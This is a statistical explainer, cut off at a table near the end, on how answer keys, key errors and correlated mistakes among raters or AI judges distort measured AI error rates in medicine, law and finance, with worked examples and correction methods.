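# How the Choice of Ground Truth Changes Measured AI Error Rates in Medicine, Law and Finance

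## What counts as a correct answer in medicine, law and finance

To measure the error rate of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, an evaluator asks it a set of questions, compares its answers with an answer key, and reports the share that do not match. AI developers usually call the answer key the ground truth, and medical researchers call it the reference standard. Who writes the key matters a good deal in medicine, law and finance because, unlike in school arithmetic, competent people who start from different materials can write different keys for the same questions.

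The *measured error rate* is the share of answers that disagree with the key. The *true error rate* is the share that are in fact wrong, which usually nobody observes. A key can itself contain wrong entries (their share is the *key error rate*), and these can push the measured rate away from the true one. But the choice of key matters even when every entry is sound. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, trace every key back to human choices about what to observe and when, which features to record, who defines the categories and who assigns them. One of their examples is a classifier of Martian terrain that reached 74% accuracy on a key with 14 terrain types. Its developers then regrouped the same pixels into 5 types and trained a new classifier, which reached 92%. The right key depends on what the people choosing a landing site need to tell apart.

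### Three sources of a key

Answer keys in medicine, law and finance come from expert consensus, primary sources or outcomes. *Expert consensus* is an answer that several professionals agree on by vote, by discussion or through a shared list of marking criteria. A *primary source* is the document or record that settles a question, such as a statute, a company filing or a patient's chart. An *outcome* is a later event or finding, such as a biopsy result, a loan default or a realised profit.

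An AI system might judge from a photograph that a mole is harmless and needs no action. If four of five dermatologists shown the same photograph vote "harmless", the system's answer is correct when measured against their majority vote.

The same answer can also be scored against a written guideline. Primary Care Notebook's *NICE urgent referral guidance for suspected malignant melanoma* sets out a checklist for moles from NICE, the body that writes clinical guidance for England. A change in size, an irregular shape and an irregular colour score two points each. A diameter of 7 mm or more, inflammation, oozing and a change in sensation score one each. At three points, the doctor should refer the patient urgently. This mole scores three because it has an irregular colour and measures 8 mm, so the key entry is "refer" and the system's answer is wrong.

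Then a surgeon removes the mole, a pathologist examines the tissue under a microscope, and it is benign. The system is right again.

Nobody made a mistake in this case. The guideline is used to decide whether to refer a patient urgently, while the biopsy is used to determine whether the mole is cancerous. NICE's *Quality statement 2* says an urgent referral is meant to have a diagnosis of cancer confirmed or ruled out within 28 days, so a referral that leads to a benign result has still served its purpose. The dermatologists judged a photograph, without touching the mole or asking the patient how it had changed.

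A filing deadline in law raises a similar problem. Someone who sues a doctor for malpractice in Colorado generally has to file a certificate of review, in which the plaintiff's lawyer declares that a qualified professional has reviewed the claim and found that it does not lack substantial justification. The Colorado Judicial Branch's *Professional Liability*, a chapter of the state's model jury instructions with commentary, gives the time limit as sixty days from service of the complaint. A court may accept a late certificate for good cause, after weighing whether the neglect was excusable, whether the claim has merit and whether the delay would be unfair to the other side. Suppose the certificate is filed on day 70 and a client asks an AI system whether the case is lost. The system's answer could be checked against the vote of a panel of litigators, who might say "probably", against the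 statute, which sets a deadline and an exception, or against the judge's decision, which might have gone the other way before another judge on the same facts.

In finance, an AI might be asked about a company that wants a three-year loan. The answer key could come from a vote of experienced credit officers on whether to lend. If the question is whether the company's debt exceeds some multiple of its earnings, the key could come from its annual report. Or the evaluator could wait three years and see whether the company repaid the loan.

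For some questions in finance, the consensus is itself the correct answer. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, gives the example of LIBOR, a reference interest rate that was an average of estimates submitted by banks rather than a true market rate. Traders spent much effort predicting it, and for that task the banks' average was correct by definition, whatever rate any bank could really have borrowed at.

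These sources overlap a little, since a guideline is a text written by expert committees and a biopsy needs a pathologist to read it. Choosing the source also takes professional judgment. *Deep learning workflow in radiology* (Montagnon, Cerny and colleagues, 2020) lists the options for a team training a system on scans: tissue samples, follow-up examinations, another type of scan, or the patient's outcome. If the team relies on human readers instead, it must decide whether to use one or several, how expert they should be, and how to adjudicate (settle) their disagreements.

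### What each source measures

A score against an expert answer key measures agreement with professionals, which is useful, particularly where professional practice is itself the standard. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, considers a system that classifies cells in bone marrow, where the percentage of plasma cells helps doctors decide whether a patient has multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Gitau argues that when two haematologists disagree about a borderline cell, neither is simply wrong, because they are applying slightly different versions of a standard that nobody has fully written down. An accuracy of 94% against such labels therefore measures how well the system fits that standard, not how often it matches clinical reality.

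A score against a primary source measures fidelity to a text, and a text covers what its writers meant it to cover. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, build a question from a published case in which a woman had repeated attacks of pancreatitis and a variant in the gene associated with cystic fibrosis. Her doctors gave her ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, and the pancreatitis resolved. Kaul and Khurshid count "effective, with low certainty" as the correct answer. A checking procedure that relies on the drug's official label passes "ineffective" instead. Yet the label contains no error. Its purpose is to limit what the manufacturer may claim in marketing, and it does not discuss uses outside the approved ones, which are common in medicine. (One recovery is thin evidence that the drug works for such patients in general, hence the "low certainty".)

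Scoring against outcomes measures whether a decision turned out well, which is often what the patient, client or investor cares about most, but the score also depends on luck. Suppose a bank approves 100 loans, each with a 3% chance of default, at an interest rate that comfortably covers the expected loss. About three borrowers will default. A credit committee that reviewed the files afterwards, without knowing who had repaid, might approve all 100 again and count no errors, while scoring against outcomes would count about three. If the 3% reflects everything anyone could have known at the time, greater skill would not have prevented those errors. Scoring against outcomes also counts a reckless loan as a correct decision if the borrower happens to repay it.

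Courts have long distinguished a bad outcome from negligence. The Colorado Judicial Branch uses the heading "No Implied Warranty of Successful Outcome" in its instructions on physicians, attorneys, and other professionals such as accountants and architects. Whitcomb Law's *Bad Outcome Negligence Jury Instruction Approved in CO Case* describes *Day v. Johnson*, in which a patient sued after complications of thyroid surgery caused a permanent speaking disability. The state's Supreme Court upheld the wording of the physician instruction, under which a judgment that turns out badly does not by itself make the physician negligent. New Mexico's version for lawyers, in NMOneSource's *Legal malpractice; attorney error in judgment* (2017), covers a strategy that proves worse than another would have been. California's, in Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 506. Alternative Methods of Care*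 (2023), covers a practitioner who chooses one medically accepted treatment when another would have been better.

A malpractice trial in effect uses two answer keys, one for the doctor's conduct and one for the patient's outcome. Colorado jurors judge the conduct by what a reasonably careful physician of the same school of medicine would have done, which expert witnesses usually need to explain to them. The outcome bears on the separate questions of whether the patient was injured and whether the doctor's conduct caused the injury. When an evaluation of an AI system reports a single error rate, that rate is normally based on only one of these keys, and readers need to know which.

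### Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

A single error rate also doesn't show which kind of mistake a system makes. For yes-or-no questions, medicine has standard terms for each kind. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, works through an example with 220 patients in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007).

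| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 44 | 1 | 45 |
| Test negative | 7 | 168 | 175 |
| Total | 51 | 169 | 220 |

*Sensitivity*, the share of true cases that the test flags, is 86.3% (44 of 51). *Specificity*, the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, is 99.4% (168 of 169). *Prevalence*, the share of the group that has the condition, is 23.2% (51 of 220). The measured error rate is 3.6% (8 of 220), and seven of the eight errors are missed cases.

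Prevalence changes a test's error rate even when its sensitivity and specificity stay fixed. If the number of people without the condition rose from 169 to 676 and the number with it stayed the same, the test would make 11 errors in 727 patients, a rate of 1.5%. In that larger group, a test that always came back negative would miss every sick person but have an error rate of only 7%.

All of these figures assume that the columns of the table correctly show who has the condition. The FDA asks for this to be established by a reference standard, the best available method of determining whether the condition is present, and acknowledges that "opinion and practice" in the medical, laboratory and regulatory community determine what qualifies. A panel of experts can construct a reference standard by agreeing on clinical criteria, provided that it does so independently of the new test's results.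 If the only available comparison is another fallible method, the FDA wants results reported as "agreement" instead of "sensitivity" and "specificity". *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (Mermel, 2021) applies the same rule to AI.

### Agreement rate and kappa

The *agreement rate* is how often two experts, or an expert and the majority, give the same answer. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, use a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians each classify 20 traces of a baby's heart rate as normal or abnormal. Both call 6 traces abnormal and 11 normal, and they disagree on the other 3, so their agreement rate is 17 out of 20, or 85%.

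Some of that would happen if neither looked at the traces. One obstetrician calls 30% of them abnormal and the other 45%. If they handed out their verdicts at random in those proportions, they would both say "abnormal" 0.30 × 0.45 = 13.5% of the time and both say "normal" 0.70 × 0.55 = 38.5% of the time, which makes 52% agreement by chance. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining distance the two have covered:

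kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. Gitau would require a figure of this kind for every dataset with expert labels before anyone interprets an accuracy claim based on that dataset. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) similarly argues that when the experts behind a majority label were very unsure, a real expert may score no better against that label than someone guessing at random.

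Neither number measures correctness. In the FDA example, the new test and an older, imperfect one agree on 211 of the 220 patients (95.9%), but both are wrong about 7 of those 211.

### The key and the grading rule

An evaluator with a key still needs a *grading rule*, which determines whether an answer counts as right or wrong when compared with the key. Suppose a company's filing gives revenue of $4,270 million and the system answers "$4.3 billion". The answer is about 0.7% too high, so it is wrong if the rule requires an exact match but correct if the rule allows a difference of 1% either way.

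Evaluators also need a rule for *abstentions*, the questions a system declines to answer. Suppose a system gets 81 of 100 questions right and 9 wrong, and abstains on 10. Its error rate is 19% if abstentions count as mistakes, 9% if they stay in the total but do not count as mistakes, and 10% if the evaluator excludes them. Diagnostic tests raise the same problem with unclear results. The FDA warns against discarding these results and suggests, as one option, reporting two sets of figures, with the unclear results counted as positive in one and negative in the other.

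The answer key can be wrong when the grading rule is right, and vice versa. Kucharski mentions that the score of an AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, on the CORE-Bench benchmark had to be raised after the model's answers exposed bugs in the automatic grading. By contrast, a rule for combining experts' votes belongs to the key, because it fixes the correct answer before any system responds. Kucharski's example is a dataset of online comments labelled by emotion, which kept a label if at least two annotators chose it. Two of the five people who read one comment picked "approval", which was enough to keep that label.

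 In this case there were none, so the key recorded "approval" alone, an emotion that three of the five readers had not chosen.

The answer key and the grading rule are harder to separate for long written answers. Evaluators often score these answers with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a grader marks as met or not met. The criteria are the key, usually an expert one. The grading rule includes how strictly the grader reads the criteria and how many points each is worth.

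## How mistakes in the answer key change the measured error rate

A wrong entry in the answer key can raise or lower a system's measured error rate. The evaluator counts a right answer to that question as a mistake, but counts a wrong answer as correct if it matches the key. The net effect depends on how often each of these happens.

### Questions with two answers

Take questions with only two possible answers, such as "refer" and "do not refer", and a grading rule that adds no mistakes of its own. Let *e* be the true error rate, *r* the key error rate, and *c* the share of questions on which the system and the key are both wrong. With two answers, a system and a key that are both wrong must match. The measured error rate *m* therefore counts only the questions on which exactly one of them is wrong. The system alone is wrong on *e* − *c* of the questions and the key alone on *r* − *c*, so

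m = (e − c) + (r − c) = e + r − 2c

The simplest assumption about *c* is that the mistakes are *independent*: the system is wrong just as often where the key is wrong as where the key is right. Then *c* = *er*. For a system with a true error rate of 5%, a key error rate of 10% and 1,000 questions, that gives:

| | Key right | Key wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right | 855 | 95 | 950 |
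| System wrong | 45 | 5 | 50 |

The evaluator counts 95 + 45 = 140 mistakes, a measured error rate of 14%, nearly three times the true rate. A perfect system would have a measured error rate of 10% against this key, and a system whose mistakes are independent of the key's can't be expected to do better.

Mistakes that the system and the key share lower the measured error rate. Suppose each has an error rate of 10%. If their mistakes are independent, the measured rate is 10 + 10 − 2 = 18%. If they are wrong on exactly the same questions, the measured rate is 0%, even though the system's true error rate is still 10%.

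By this formula, the measured rate is lower than the true one whenever *c* is more than half of *r*, meaning the system repeats more than half of the key's mistakes. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, calls a similar condition a "tendency to wrongly agree" and applies it to a rapid COVID-19 test. Researchers had compared the test with a laboratory PCR test, usually on swabs from the same part of the nose or throat, so both tests are likely to miss an infection if a swab picks up no virus. In the final results of one study, the rapid test missed 15.4% of the people who tested positive by PCR. Obradović calculates that if PCR misses 10% of infected people and never gives a false alarm, the rapid test missed between 20% and 23.9% of infected people.

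*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* mentions two reasons tests can make the same mistakes: they measure the same substance in the blood, or they all depend on how severe the disease is. An AI system that learned from radiologists' labels may likewise repeat the radiologists' habitual mistakes, and a key written by radiologists would then hide them. In an extreme example, Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulates a classifier that is no more accurate than a coin toss and scores it against a key that is wrong in 30% of cases. The classifier is also wrong in all of those cases, so by the formula its measured error rate is 50 + 30 − 60 = 20%.

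An evaluator who knows *m* and *r* but not *c* can still tell that the true error rate lies between the difference and the sum of *m* and *r*. If both are 10%, the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 20%, as in a worked example in Obradović's paper. Assuming that the AI and the answer key tend to agree on wrong answers narrows the range to between 10% and 20%.

### Questions with many answers

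When a question has several wrong answers, the system and the key can both be wrong and still disagree, and the evaluator then counts a mistake. Let *s* be the share of questions on which they give the same wrong answer. The formula becomes

m = e + r − c − s

When each question has only two possible answers, *s* equals *c* and the formula reduces to the earlier one. Suppose again that the system and the key are wrong on the same 10% of questions. If their wrong answers always match, the measured error rate is 0%. If they never match, it is 10%, which happens to be the system's true error rate.

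If the system's mistakes are independent of those in the answer key, the number of answer options makes little difference to the measured error rate. With five options and wrong answers picked at random, the system with a true error rate of 5% has a measured error rate of 14.4%, compared with 14% with two options. It matters much more whether the system and the answer key tend to have the same wrong answers.

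Language models (AI systems that produce text) often make the same mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looks at 160 ten-option questions that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. The share of models choosing the most popular wrong answer was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100% across these questions. If the models had picked among the nine wrong answers at random, that share would have been about 23%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes. If one model drafts or checks an answer key, a second model may therefore get credit for repeating the first one's errors.

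### When a flawed key changes a ranking

People often care less about a system's exact error rate than about which of two systems is better. With two answers, and mistakes independent of the key's for both systems, the ranking survives. The formula can be rewritten as m = r + (1 − 2r)e, so the gap between two systems shrinks by the factor 1 − 2*r* and keeps its sign as long as fewer than half of the key's entries are wrong. At a key error rate of 10%, a true gap of 5 points becomes a measured gap of 4. (A smaller gap is harder to detect. The number of questions needed grows roughly with 1/(1 − 2r)², so this key would call for about 56% more of them.)

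Suppose that system A has a true error rate of 8%, system B has a true error rate of 12%, and the key error rate is still 10%. A's mistakes are independent of the key's, so its measured rate is 8 + 10 − 1.6 = 16.4%. B and the key make the same mistake in 8% of cases, so B's measured rate is 12 + 10 − 16 = 6%. B therefore appears to make just over a third as many mistakes as A, even though it actually makes more.

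A smaller overlap can also reverse the ranking. B overtakes A when its shared mistakes exceed A's by more than half of the true gap, which is 2 points here. This could happen if B's developers trained it on labels from the same experts who wrote the key, and A's developers did not.

A ranking can also reverse when whoever marks the answers makes more mistakes on one system's answers than on the other's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Measured against the known answers, Gemma was ahead by 4.8 percentage points. When another AI model, Mistral Large, judged the answers instead, Gemma appeared to be 12.7 points behind, and with a second AI judge it appeared to be 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones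 when the answers came from Qwen. Both confidence intervals lay entirely on the wrong side of zero, so collecting more answers of the same kind would only have made the wrong conclusion look more certain.

Model rankings in medicine can be just as fragile. In *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) took image datasets labelled by several people and replaced the majority label with the average of the individual labels. This changed which model came first on several chest X-ray tasks. Neither answer key is the truth, so the result can't settle which model is better.

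### Rare conditions

A key with a low error rate can still be badly wrong about a rare condition. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people are ill. The key correctly marks all 100 as ill, but it also marks 2% of the 9,900 healthy people, another 198, as ill. A perfect system flags only the 100 who are ill, so its measured sensitivity against this key is 100 out of 298, or 34%.

The measured error rate is only 2%, but all of the errors lower sensitivity, which is often the most important figure in screening. Specificity is unaffected because the system flags no one labeled healthy in the key.

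Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, give the general formula for independent mistakes. If *p* is the prevalence, Se and Sp the system's true sensitivity and specificity, and Se_K and Sp_K those of the key, then

apparent sensitivity = [p × Se × Se_K + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)(1 − Sp_K)] / [p × Se_K + (1 − p)(1 − Sp_K)]

The denominator is the share of people whom the key marks as ill. With the same key and a prevalence of 20%, the perfect system's apparent sensitivity would be 93%. Sensitivity is independent of prevalence only if the key is perfect, but medical researchers often treat it as a fixed property of a test.

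A key that labels ill people as healthy does much less harm here. If the key missed 20 of the 100 ill people and made no other mistakes, the perfect system would have a measured sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 99.8%. Mistakes that the system shares with the key are again more dangerous, because they are not counted as errors. A system that flagged all 100 ill people and the 198 healthy people whom the first key labelled as ill would score 100% on both measures, although two thirds of the people it flagged would be healthy.

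### Correcting for a known key error rate

If the key error rate is known, an evaluator can run the two-answer formula backwards:

e = (m − r) / (1 − 2r)

A measured rate of 14% and a key error rate (*r*) of 10% give a corrected rate of (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 5%, as expected. The correction assumes two possible answers, independent mistakes and an accurate figure for *r*. Small errors in *r* change the result considerably. An estimate of 8% would give a corrected rate of 7.1%, and an estimate of 12% would give 2.6%.

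For system B, whose measured error rate is 6%, the correction gives −5%. An error rate cannot be negative, so either the system's mistakes overlap with the key's, the figure for *r* is too high, or the sample was unlucky. A plausible result does not prove that the mistakes are independent, because a measured rate of 14% with a 10% key error rate is compatible with any true rate from 4% to 24%.

To estimate *r*, someone with access to better evidence can recheck a random sample of the key. Rechecking only the questions on which the system and the key disagree takes less effort, but it misses the mistakes they share. Even a perfect recheck of this kind would correct only the entries on which the key alone was wrong, so the measured rate would become *e* − *c*, which is never higher than the true rate. The measured rates would now be 7.2% for system A and 4% for system B, so the ranking would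 still be wrong.

The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Correcting disagreements between noisy human-annotated data and predictions* simulates rechecking the documents on which an AI coder and human coders disagree, using 100 documents and humans who are right 80% of the time. In one run, the AI coder found 77% of the relevant documents but appeared to find only 63% when scored against the humans' combined labels. After the disagreements were perfectly corrected, it appeared to find 79%. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) rechecked disagreements in real data. Of 35 apparent mistakes by o3-mini, 10 were actually the annotators' mistakes, as were 13 of 31 for GPT-4o. The paper notes that the annotators might also have been wrong where the models agreed with them. Medical researchers call rechecking disagreements discrepant analysis. Most of the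 literature and the FDA advise against it, according to Subtil and colleagues, who still expect it to beat the alternatives in some situations.

The simple correction uses one error rate for the whole key. Often the two kinds of mistake have different rates, and the *Rogan-Gladen estimator*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978, allows for this. They wanted to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test:

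true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the estimator to 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test. Twelve of them, or 5.3%, tested positive. In an earlier study, the test had a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%, and correcting for these lowers the estimated HIV prevalence to 2.4%. But the specificity came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate.

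*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same formula works for an AI judge that marks answers as correct or incorrect. The "condition" is now that an answer is correct. The paper considers a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. This judge gives a system with a true accuracy of 90% a score of 84%, and one with a true accuracy of 50% a score of 60%. It overstates accuracy when the true value is below 75% and understates it when the true value is above 75%. If both kinds of mistake have the same rate *r*, the estimator reduces to the simple correction above.

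People have to mark some of the answers themselves to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points requires about 200 human-marked answers, even if the judge marks an unlimited number. The method also treats the human marks as correct, so it doesn't remove mistakes that the people and the system share.

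The Rogan-Gladen estimate also assumes that the judge is as reliable on the answers it marks as on those used to calibrate it. That assumption failed in Fiedler's biology test. When both models shared one set of calibration answers, the estimate put Gemma 33 points behind, further from the truth than the raw score. Calibrating the judge separately for each model removed the false precision, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++, which starts from the human marks for each model and uses the judge's scores only to adjust them, did better. With Mistral Large as the judge, it correctly put Gemma ahead, though by 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8.

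Similar formulas correct a system's sensitivity and specificity instead of its overall score. In a made-up example in *On determining the sensitivity and specificity of a new diagnostic test* (Habibzadeh, 2022), a new test finds 71% of the cases identified by an older, imperfect test, and the correction raises its sensitivity to 95%. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compares two such formulas on data from a test for precancerous cells, with a biopsy as the imperfect key. The first formula raised the test's sensitivity from 65% to 89%, and the second lowered it to 50%. In simulations where the test and the key made mistakes independently, only the first formula was accurate, although it sometimes gave impossible values when prevalence was below 10%. Both formulas failed when the mistakes were more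 than slightly correlated.

### Estimating key error from several raters

Often nobody knows the key error rate, and there is no better evidence to check the key against. Statisticians have developed ways of estimating it from the pattern of agreement among several imperfect raters. A simple version shows why this can work. Suppose three doctors answer the same yes-or-no questions, have equal error rates *r*, and make independent mistakes. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, and a little algebra gives

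2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (1 − 2r)²

If each pair agrees on 82% of the questions, the left side is 0.64, so 1 − 2*r* is 0.8 and *r* is 10%. An *r* of 90% also solves the equation, but the analyst rules it out by assuming that doctors do better than chance. The analyst can calculate *r* without knowing any of the correct answers. If the three error rates differ, the three pairwise agreement rates are just enough to find them.

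The *Hui-Walter model*, from 1980, does this for two tests or raters and two groups of people. There are six unknowns: a sensitivity and a specificity for each rater, and the prevalence in each group. The results in each group fall into four combinations (both positive, both negative, and two ways to disagree), whose shares must add up to 100%. Each group therefore supplies three independent figures, six in all, which is enough. The probability that both raters say "positive" in a group with prevalence *p*, for example, is

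Se₁ × Se₂ × p + (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)(1 − p)

*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the assumptions: prevalence differs between the groups, each test is equally accurate in both groups, and the tests' mistakes are independent among the ill and among the healthy. These assumptions are hard to satisfy. *Latent class evaluation of the performance of serological tests*, which studies tests for a bacterial infection in Tanzanian livestock, notes that other infections can cause false positives and may be more common in some herds than in others, so a test's accuracy may differ between herds. The tests' mistakes were also not independent, so the researchers had to add a term for shared mistakes.

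The *Dawid-Skene model*, from 1979, handles many raters and any number of possible answers. It usually starts from the majority answer to each question. It then estimates a *confusion matrix* for each rater, a table of how often that rater gives each answer when a particular answer is correct. Next, it works out the probable answers again, giving more weight to raters who seem more reliable, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains, the model can capture a rater who errs mostly in one direction, but it does not measure how hard each question is.

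None of these methods can detect shared mistakes, because agreement is their only evidence. In the example of the three doctors, if 10% of cases mislead all of them and each doctor independently makes mistakes on 5% of the rest, each doctor's true error rate is 14.5%. But they all agree on the misleading cases, so any two of them disagree on only 8.6% of all cases, and the equation puts their error rate at 4.5%. The estimate for a key based on their majority vote is even further off. Under the model, about 0.6% of its entries would be wrong, but the real figure is 10.7%.

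Giving raters different weights can make matters worse. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three AI annotators, two of which have similar training data and instructions. A method that assumes the annotators are independent counts the agreement between those two as two separate pieces of evidence, and so chooses the opposite of the answer that the full probabilities support.

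Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the problem on real models. Nine AI judges from seven model families decided, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The key was the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' mistakes was 0.39, and a standard formula turns this into a number of effectively independent votes:

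9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

A majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, the best single judge 71.8%, and the Dawid-Skene model 70.7%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their mistakes had been independent. Some sentence pairs were ambiguous, so the human majority may not always have been right. But even on pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

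Choosing judges from different companies barely helped, as the three pairs with the most similar mistakes each combined judges from different model families. Using a different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with another kind of AI judge that scores answers against rubrics, and finds that the language models repeated nearly all of that judge's confident errors.

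More elaborate models allow for shared mistakes, but the analyst has to specify which raters share them and in what way. Subtil and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with different assumptions about shared mistakes fitted the same data equally well but gave different accuracy figures, and the ratings alone were not enough to tell which was right. Even so, in the simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming independence was usually better than treating an imperfect test as perfect. To find mistakes that all the raters share, an evaluator needs another kind of evidence for at least some cases, such as a biopsy or the original document.

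## Answer keys made by expert agreement

When experts supply the correct answers, an evaluator can ask one expert, take a vote among several, bring in another to settle disagreements, or have experts write marking criteria. Each method loses part of the experts' opinion in turning it into something a computer can score against.

### Turning opinions into a key

An answer key made by a single reader is the cheapest, but it doesn't record the reader's doubts or how many colleagues would have answered differently. The same reader might also answer differently on another day. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. On samples with atypia (cells that look abnormal but are not cancer), they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

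A majority vote reduces the effect of individual mistakes, but the resulting key doesn't show whether the experts voted six to nothing or four to two. In *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens*, six pathologists who specialise in skin classified 73 tissue samples as either common warts or squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. They were unanimous on 43 samples. They split three to three on five, so a majority vote gives no answer for those. Most of them classified another four as warts, though these were labelled as cancer in the study's original key. A system that called those four samples warts would make four errors against the original key and none against the vote, a difference of 5.5 percentage points in its measured error rate.

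Aparna Elangovan and colleagues, in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, use breast-screening data in which two doctors read each mammogram independently and an adjudicator gave a third opinion to settle any disagreement. The adjudicated label looks the same as one on which the first two doctors agreed. Elangovan and colleagues recommend counting the adjudicator as one more expert, because a different adjudicator might have sided with the other doctor.

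Once a dataset has merged its experts' opinions, they are hard to separate. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) uses SCIN, a public collection of skin photographs that patients took themselves. To compare AI models with individual dermatologists, the researchers had to work out who had given which diagnosis, and they could do so for only 78 of the 318 cases that all three dermatologists had considered gradable. Those 78 had more diagnoses per case and lower confidence than the other 240, so scores on them probably understate how well both the models and the dermatologists would do on the rest.

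Experts who write a rubric leave out whatever they did not think of or did not consider worth a point. Two physicians could write quite different rubrics for the same question, and a system scored on one gets no credit for meeting criteria that appear only in the other.

### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is a large rubric-based test of medical AI. It consists of 5,000 health conversations, and the AI system has to write the next reply in each. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote the rubrics, each for one conversation. Language models generated most of the conversations.

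Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the score is the points a reply earns divided by the most it could have earned. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for telling a man with chest pain to call an ambulance, 6 for asking about his medicines and 4 for plain language, and subtracts 5 for stating a diagnosis with false certainty. A reply that tells him in plain language to call an ambulance, but also states a diagnosis with false certainty and doesn't ask about his medicines, earns 10 + 4 − 5 = 9 points out of 20, or 45%. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar benchmark for clinical practice in China, calls this scoring compensatory, because points gained on one criterion can make up for points lost on another. Its own benchmark sets a threshold that a reply has to reach.

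An AI model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria each reply meets. To check its marking, OpenAI had physicians mark replies against 34 criteria that several physicians had validated, such as whether a reply handles an emergency properly. Physicians agreed with each other between 55% and 75% of the time, and GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians in the same range. GPT-4.1 is therefore about as good a stand-in for a physician as another physician would be. The result is less reassuring about the key, because a second physician marking the same replies would have decided many points differently. These differences partly cancel out over thousands of replies, but even purely random ones narrow the measured gap between good and bad systems, as random mistakes in a yes-or-no key do.

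### Where physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the physicians' judgments to find out where the disagreement comes from. The data contain 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one reply. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Usually only two of them had judged a case, so most disagreements have no majority answer.

The physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, but they would have agreed on about 65% by chance, because they marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore a little under 0.4. Agreement between physicians measured by macro F1, which gives the rarer verdict "not met" as much weight as "met", ranges from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the topic.

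Differences in how harshly physicians mark accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in the marks. The choice of criterion accounted for 15.8%, because some criteria are easier to meet than others, and the remaining 81.8% was at the level of the individual case. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual markers lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points, so training physicians to be equally strict would do very little to reduce disagreement.

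The 81.8% includes both disagreement between markers and real differences in whether replies meet a criterion, because the statistical model has no separate term for the case. When marks can only be "met" or "not met", the variance within a case is half the rate at which two markers disagree, or about 0.11. Disagreement over the same case therefore makes up roughly 60% of the total variance of 0.18.

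Most of this disagreement is hard to predict. The criterion explains only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagree. No two medical specialties differed significantly, and a model trained on the full text of each case did no better than chance. One factor did stand out. Physicians had separately sorted some of the conversations by what was uncertain about them, and Borgohain and Mariathas compared the disagreement rates:

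| What was uncertain | Cases | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only the medicine itself | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

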